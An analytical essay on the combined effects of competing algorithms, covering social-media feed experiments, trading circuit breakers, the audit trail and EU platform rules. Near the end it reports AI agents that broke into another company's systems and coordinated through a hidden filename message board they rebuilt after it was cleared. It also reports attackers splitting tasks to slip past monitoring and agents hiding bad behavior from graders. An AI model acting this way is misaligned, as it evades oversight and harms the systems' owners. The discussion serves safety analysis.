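Earlier experiments changed one platform at a time. Researchers working with Meta around the 2020 election gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. In other tests, they reduced reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

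Users could have found the missing material on other sites, which would explain the null results, but Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found an effect after altering only X. Their browser extension moved down posts likely to increase hostility between parties, and after ten days the gap in people's feelings toward the parties had narrowed by 2.1 points. That is more than the 1.5 points Stray and colleagues achieved on three platforms over several months.

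Changing a single feed can therefore be enough to have an effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge research team, suggests that the Meta studies found no effect because they tested different algorithms. Showing people fewer posts from their own side, for example, may not have the same effect as showing them posts that both sides value. This seems the better explanation, but nobody has yet tested the same ranker on one platform and on several.

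### Hiding toxic posts

Two other experiments removed posts instead of rearranging them. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people who used social media heavily on desktop computers. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from the treatment group. "Toxic" meant rude or disrespectful enough that some people might leave a discussion, and the extension hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten readers would label this way. It hid 7 percent of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent.

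Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of about 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22 percent, on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the extra time went to other social media sites, such as Reddit.

The shift shows why a platform might hesitate to clean up its feed alone. It would lose users' time and advertising revenue, and its rivals would gain some of that time. An app that alone sends fewer notifications faces the same difficulty. Even three large platforms acting together would have lost time to a fourth. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Reddit was one of the altered sites, and it lost time instead of gaining it.

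The loss of engagement isn't inevitable. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the ranker that moved toxic posts down appeared to increase time on X. It kept the toxic posts in the feed and moved better ones up, while the extension in the earlier experiment hid posts without replacing them.

Less time on a site doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. People may dislike quarrels and still be unable to resist reading them, in which case a ranker trained on clicks will show them more.

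In the second experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), 664 people used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding toxic posts unexpectedly worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations on standard questionnaires. It also raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12.1 percentage points.

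Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which is the best clue to the cause. A rude post may come from a friend or be about an argument that everyone a person knows is following, so hiding it can leave that person out. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from peers than from celebrities and organizations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Hiding a similar number of randomly chosen posts had no effect on mental health, so the cause wasn't simply that people saw fewer posts.

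The researchers ran the study once during the 2024 election campaign and once outside it, with similar results, and symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey. The finding is surprising and comes from only a few hundred people, so it needs replication. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, though none of their rankers hid toxic posts completely. Other experiments have found that leaving Facebook slightly improves well-being. These findings can all be true, since quitting removes more than toxic posts, including flattering pictures of other people's lives.

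The studies are not fully independent. Stalinski and Beknazar-Yuzbashev worked on the two toxicity experiments and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and the 2026 experiment shares software with the Challenge.

### The spread of short video

Competition for users' time also changes what platforms build. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos, mostly from strangers, that an algorithm selects for each viewer. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube launched Shorts, and Snapchat launched Spotlight. By January 2025, Americans spent 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on posts from friends. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

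Rivals could arrive at the same product in several ways. They might copy one another, discover the same effective design separately, or coordinate implicitly. The records should look different in each case:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Imitation | A firm adopts the design after a rival succeeds with it, and internal documents name that rival |
| Separate discovery | A firm's own tests favor the design before it knows of the rival's success, and the design also spreads where the rival is absent |
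| Implicit coordination | Each firm gives up a gain it could make alone, and others retaliate if one of them stops doing so |

The evidence of imitation is strong for the short-video format. The District Court cites internal documents in which Meta's managers worried about TikTok, and Judge Boasberg found that Meta copied TikTok to keep users from leaving. TikTok in turn copied Meta by adding a tab for friends' videos, though people spend only about 1 percent of their TikTok time in it. Several apps had earlier copied Snapchat's disappearing "stories".

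Both companies had reasons to emphasize the resemblance. Meta's legal defense was stronger if TikTok was a close rival, and TikTok was describing its competitors to a regulator. But Boasberg found Meta's internal business documents more persuasive than its executives' trial testimony, and the documents showed the same concern.

Conditions common to all the platforms also played a part. Between 2011 and 2024, the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35 to 91 percent. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and recommendation algorithms became good enough to find strangers' clips that interested people more than their friends' updates. Meta was already debating a larger investment in video in 2018, and YouTube's outage that year helped persuade it to invest. Even without TikTok, Meta might eventually have built something like Reels, but probably not as quickly or in a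 form so similar to TikTok.

Little in this history suggests implicit coordination. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, and TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2022, because Reels carried fewer advertisements than the posts it displaced. Firms coordinating to protect their profits would more likely have left short video alone. The outcome is closer to the notification game described earlier, in which both apps escalate.

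Coordination would be easier to detect in the number of advertisements. A platform that shows more of them earns more per hour of use but risks losing users to rivals. Weekly figures from several platforms could show whether the others follow when one adds advertisements, and whether they respond quickly when one cuts back. Shared seasonal demand could also make the figures move together, so researchers would need to observe how rivals respond to a change that one firm made for its own reasons.

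People at these companies chose the short-video format, but the ranking algorithms that fill the feeds might converge without anyone choosing it, even if no firm watched its rivals. The algorithms learn from largely the same viewers, and creators often post the same clip on every platform. Researchers could log the clips that each app recommends to the same people, exclude those posted on several apps, and check whether a change in one app's recommendations appears in the others' after they retrain. If it did, one algorithm would be influencing another through their shared viewers.

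### Phones, volunteers and retraining

The browser experiments mostly did not cover phones, where people do most of their social media browsing. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their browsing on a desktop computer, but these people could still open an unaltered feed on a phone. The researchers think this reduced the effects they measured. Participants might also have moved to their phones when the desktop feed became less interesting. In the 2025 toxicity experiment, treated users posted less from their phones, according to Twitter's records, but this evidence covers only posting on one site. The 2026 experiment found no shift toward phones. None of the three altered TikTok or Instagram, so no experiment has yet studied feed changes together with the phone-based rivalry in the Meta case.

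Another limitation is that the participants were volunteers. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. About 62 percent identified as Democrats or leaned Democratic. The dropout rate didn't differ between groups, so comparing them is fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never install such software.

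The platforms' algorithms might also counteract a change. When a user stops responding to toxic posts, a ranker could offer more of them or try something else. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked for this in the 2025 experiment by measuring the toxicity of the posts that platforms sent, before the extension hid any. Average toxicity was the same in both groups, so the recommendation algorithms did not appear to respond within six weeks.

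If a platform changed everyone's feed, all its retraining data would come from people with altered feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger reductions in polarization in that case, since less polarized people share less divisive material and creators adapt to what the ranker rewards. But rival platforms would retrain too, and one that kept showing toxic posts might attract some of the users, as Reddit seems to have done on a small scale.

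Members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network, through the GreenEarth project. The project would put such rankers into regular use, including on phones. But Bluesky's users choose their own feeds, so the first results will again come from volunteers, and the larger platforms will have little reason to respond.

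## Who can observe the combined effect

The browser extensions let researchers follow one person across Facebook, X and Reddit. The companies behind those sites have far more data and run much larger experiments, but each sees mainly its own service. Advertising trackers give them some information about what people do elsewhere, but not about what a rival's ranker showed those people.

### Two successful tests and no gain

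Suppose two video apps, A and B, each develop a version that starts the next clip automatically. Users like these versions slightly less but find them harder to stop using. The figures are invented and show minutes per user per day, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps its old version | B launches its new version |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old version** | 30, 30 | 28, 32 |
| **A launches its new version** | 32, 28 | 30, 30 |

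App A tests its new version while app B still runs its old one. Users with the new version spend 32 minutes on A and the rest spend 30, so A measures a gain of two minutes. B runs the same kind of test and also measures a gain of two minutes. After both new versions launch, people go back to spending 30 minutes on each app, but they like both apps less than before.

Neither company would have detected the combined effect by testing at the same time as the other. If each gives its new version to a random half of its users, A's new version averages 31 minutes and its old version 29, because B's new version is equally common in both groups. Keeping a few users on the old version after the launch, as companies often do, doesn't help either. Those users spend 28 minutes on A while everyone else spends 30, which appears to confirm the gain, although A's average is back where it started. A's managers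 may notice the flat average, but the season or a weak month for new clips could explain it just as well.

A's test correctly predicts that A would lose two minutes if it alone went back to the old version. But measuring the combined effect of the two launches requires comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, and neither company's test includes that comparison.

A company's model of its users can go wrong in the same way. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model in which a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality is fixed at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If a second app also drains 0.5 from the viewer's attention span at each step, both settle at 1. The first app's engineers, fitting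 the original model to their own data, would conclude that no attention carries over from one video to the next. Dean and colleagues reviewed models of this kind for recommender systems and found that researchers mostly used them to anticipate or control effects on society, and seldom to monitor what was happening.

### Halts and price limits

After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction, partly because each market kept its own records. Since then, finance has gone further than any other field toward *system-wide monitoring*, which means observing the combined behavior of all the optimizers acting on a population instead of checking each one separately.

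The bluntest tool is to halt the whole market. American exchanges already had a rule for this in 2010, but it required the Dow to fall at least 10 percent, and the Dow fell less than that in the flash crash. Under the current rules, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent ends the day's trading. The rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Its main strength is that it works without anyone knowing the cause of the fall.

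A separate mechanism, limit up-limit down (LULD), covers individual stocks. For most large companies, it prevents trades more than 5 percent above or below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes. Accenture traded at one cent in the flash crash. With an average price near $40, it could not have traded below about $38 under this rule.

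The limits respond to how quickly a price changes. A share that loses half a percent every minute stays only a little over 1 percent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the limit, but after an hour it has lost 26 percent of its value. Pauses in single shares can also interfere with one another. According to SEC staff, there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on August 24, 2015. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders can't keep a fund's price in line with its holdings while trading in either is paused.

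The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the plan's price limits, and in a letter to the SEC, the plan's operators credit the limits with reducing the harm from sudden price movements. The operators are the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, so they are assessing their own scheme. They have also extended it to overnight trading, which exchanges expected to begin on December 6, 2026. The SEC approved the overnight limits after receiving no comments on them. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* reports that the New York Stock Exchange's session will run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* quotes the exchanges' argument that conditions at night may make another flash crash more likely.

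### The audit trail

Halts and limits contain a crash, but regulators need trading records to explain it. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order in American shares and options. Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. Each firm reports its part under its own label. The database links the labels and gives the whole chain one number, so regulators can follow the order from start to finish and see what everyone else was doing in the same seconds. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), no other source gives regulators order-level data across markets.

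The trail can be used to reconstruct events but not to warn of them as they happen, because the final linked records arrive on the fifth trading day after the trade. The exchanges reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash that prompted it.

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The original plan expected 14.6 trillion records a year, but 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. Figures in the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) imply that cloud computing costs fell from $1.25 per million events in 2022 to 88 cents in 2024. The operators became more efficient, but trading programs sent more messages, so the total computing bill hardly changed.

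The SEC has been cutting the system back since late 2024. It stopped requiring links between the quotes of options market makers, which make up a huge share of the traffic. In January 2026, it ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and birth dates. In March, it approved a spending cap and looser deadlines, and let operators delete data more than three years old. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) puts the expected savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The three-year limit matters for slow cases such as that of Sarao, whose spoofing program was running in May 2010, almost five years before prosecutors charged him.

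On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. The industry pays for the database now. Citadel, Nasdaq and other firms had already supported public funding (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). Comments are open until January 25, 2027. In June, Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had urged the SEC not to dismantle the trail any further.

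Fast events would be hard to put in order under the proposal, because most firms would have to keep their clocks only within 50 milliseconds of official time. One firm's clock could be 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 slow, so two events less than a tenth of a second apart could appear in the wrong order. Trading programs can react to each other many times in that interval.

The trail has two other gaps that are relevant to interacting algorithms. It doesn't cover futures, although the flash crash began in a futures contract. It also identifies the account behind an order but not the model that chose the order. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to record a code for the algorithm responsible. But each firm assigns its own codes, so if two banks rented the same model, it would appear under two unrelated codes.

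Central banks have begun to worry about that kind of hidden similarity. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms relying on the same AI models or data could take similar positions and amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. The quantitative funds of August 2007 had a hidden similarity in their share holdings, which would have appeared in a record of orders only once they started selling.

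### European rules for platforms and models

Nobody keeps a comparable record of what different services show the same person. The closest legal equivalent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess the systemic risks from its own service, including its algorithms, at least once a year and before major changes. Outside auditors check each company's compliance annually.

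In the example of the two video apps, both companies could honestly report that time on their own service hadn't risen. Every year, a board of national regulators and the European Commission must bring the companies' assessments together in a report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. However, an effect missing from every assessment will probably be missing from the report too. The law also lists cooperation with other platforms as one way to reduce a risk, but a company first has to identify a shared risk.

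Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request data from platforms. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator then asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object, for example because releasing the data would expose trade secrets. This procedure took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

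A researcher can apply for data from several platforms, and many of the largest have their European headquarters in Ireland, under the same regulator. She could ask A and B for the dates and results of their tests and see that both had launched without gaining anything. Following individuals would be much harder, since she would need their consent or an identifier that both companies use. The 45-million threshold also leaves out many of the food delivery, shopping and game apps that send notifications to the same phones.

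The EU's AI Act assesses AI models individually. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they pose and report serious incidents. The Act defines those risks by what a model can do, and it has no test for the combined effect of advice from four assistants on one person when each assistant stays within its own provider's limits. The Commission enforces the Act against the largest companies, so it could in principle compare their files, but the Act doesn't require anyone to estimate the combined effect on people who use all these services.

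Article 36 of the Digital Services Act is a rough counterpart to a market-wide trading halt. It lets the Commission require large platforms to take emergency measures during a serious threat to public security or public health. But an outside event has to trigger these measures, whereas a trading halt responds to the market itself, such as a 7 percent fall in an index, and there is no comparable index for attention.

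### Measuring what reaches one person

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose two measures a regulator could request. *Pull* is the value a user gets from a ranking, as a share of the most the platform could have delivered with what it knows about her. *Push* is the same share for an advertiser or anyone else who wants her attention. Suppose she values three posts at 3, 2 and 1, and the positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best order gives her 3 + 1.26 + 0.5, or 4.76. If an advertiser gets the post she values least moved to the top, she gets 1 + 1.89 + 1, or 3.89, so pull falls from 1 to 0.82. Push for that advertiser rises from 0.5 to 1.

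Platforms already calculate the numbers these measures require, so they could report the measures with little extra work. But each platform's score compares its ranking only with other rankings of its own posts, so two apps could both score 0.95 for a person who would rather have stopped using both and gone to bed an hour earlier. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures infer what people want from what they do, which may differ from what is good for them.

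Independent panels collect data from volunteers' own devices, across the services they use. Researchers on Stanford's Human Screenome Project take a screenshot of a volunteer's phone every five seconds while it is on, whatever the app. The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University collects data from volunteers' browsers and phones, with a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. These panels can count things that no company can, such as how many notifications one person received in an evening or how many services promoted the same product to her that day.

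Panels are much worse than platforms at detecting small effects. If daily time on the two video apps varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-minute difference between them. With 2,500 in each, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is just over three minutes. A platform with tens of millions of users can detect a difference of a few seconds. Researchers using a panel also can't choose who gets which version of an app, because they only observe.

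### Seventy percent and thirty percent

American courts have had to divide responsibility without such measurements. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury set compensation at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her case was the first of many similar California lawsuits to reach a verdict. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, but it did not have to divide responsibility because Meta was the only company on trial.

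The two percentages add up to 100, but the effects of two services don't have to. Suppose a teenager comes to harm only if she spends more than four hours a day online, and she spends three on one app and two on another. Without either one of the apps, she would have stayed below four hours and avoided the harm. Each app's effect is therefore 100 percent of the harm, and the two effects add up to 200 percent. If the harm instead grew steadily with every hour, the shares would be 60 and 40 percent. A jury can still reasonably decide that one company behaved worse than the other, but its split is a judgment about fault rather than an estimate of each app's effect.

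California's test for causation is whether a company's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Several companies can each meet that test, so it suits cases like this fairly well. A service that contributed only a little, such as one of forty apps sending notifications, would probably not be liable.

### Proposals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, examines failures that arise when AI agents from different organizations interact. It distinguishes three situations by how much common authority the agents' owners have. In the first, one organization controls every agent. In the second, several organizations accept shared rules, as on a marketplace. In the third, the agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists and failures can appear across a whole population.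 Stock exchanges are in the second situation, which is why they could agree on price limits. Apps that compete for a person's time on the same evening are mostly in the third.

Reid and colleagues describe who could act on each risk and find that tests of several agents together and standards for identifying agents are still missing. They make no policy recommendations and focus more on how agents affect one another than on how agents affect people.

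Shared incident reporting is the easiest proposal to adopt, and the AI Act already requires some of it from individual providers, but it depends on somebody noticing an incident. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board made of filenames. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing it was there, and the agents set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests, so the case is weak evidence of how well monitoring works when it is on. The providers of the two video apps would have had nothing to report, since both saw only good results.

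Anderson's broader lesson is that a group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has. Monitoring usually follows one agent at a time, and a hacking group got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing an attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model can all fail in the same situation. He warns that if agents earn high rewards for bad behavior, adding an AI grader gives them an incentive to hide it better. Penalizing a platform's ranker for a particular score could create the same incentive if a regulator did it.

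These incidents involved agents doing computer tasks, and the agents were often copies of one company's model. The incidents are good evidence that checking agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group, but weaker evidence about rival companies that steer people.

Agent identification would label each AI agent with its operator and perhaps the model it runs on. Regulators could then see when supposedly independent shopping assistants or pricing agents share a model, which Europe's trading codes don't reveal. This would only work if the labels named models in the same way for every company. But rivals could read the labels too. A pricing agent that recognized a rival as a copy of itself could predict the rival's response, which would help keep prices high.

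A joint test would fill in the missing cell of the table above. A and B would each assign their new version to users at random and send a third party a coded list of users, versions and minutes. The third party would match the lists and publish only four averages. Under the same assumption as before, the test would need about 25,000 users in each cell, a tiny fraction of a large platform's users. It would measure people's direct responses. To measure the effects of retraining as well, both companies would have to divide their users by city and train separate models.

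The companies have little reason to take part in the test. Users might be best off if both companies withdrew the new version, but an agreement between competitors to do that could break antitrust law. A regulator would probably have to order the test and decide how to act on the results.

### Surveillance, leaks and coordination

Critics of the stock market's audit trail object to the data collection itself, regardless of cost. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, defends people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall also reports that an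 investigation into leaked case files at the SEC strengthened that argument in July.

Removing names reduces the damage from a leak but makes the data less useful. The SEC notes that regulators still rely on older systems to ask brokers for information because the trail no longer contains personal details. The same objections apply more strongly to records of attention. A record of everything a person watched, read and asked an assistant would reveal their health, politics and religion, and replacing their name with a code offers little protection when the content can identify them. Screenshots also capture messages from friends who never agreed to join a study. Averages from a joint test are far safer than a permanent record of individuals, but they cover only what the test was designed to measure.

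Publishing data can also help the observed companies coordinate. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, prices had risen by 15 to 20 percent. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), attribute the rise to weaker competition, since each firm could now see whether its rivals were offering secret discounts. Weekly figures on how many advertisements or notifications each app sends could help companies coordinate in a similar way. Users might welcome this if it led to fewer notifications, but if it led to more advertisements in every feed, they would have no better app to switch to.

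Publishing data after a delay is one safeguard against companies using it to coordinate. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, a price cut was profitable if the rival took more than ten hours to respond, so figures published a day late would not have helped the stations keep prices up. The RealPage settlement similarly allows the company to train on competitors' data only after twelve months. But delay protects less well against coordination on things that change slowly, such as the number of advertisements in a feed, because last quarter's figures are still a good guide. It also makes the data useless to outsiders who want to stop a spiral as it happens. A regulator could keep the live data and publish only delayed summaries, but people would then have to trust it to watch closely and prevent leaks.
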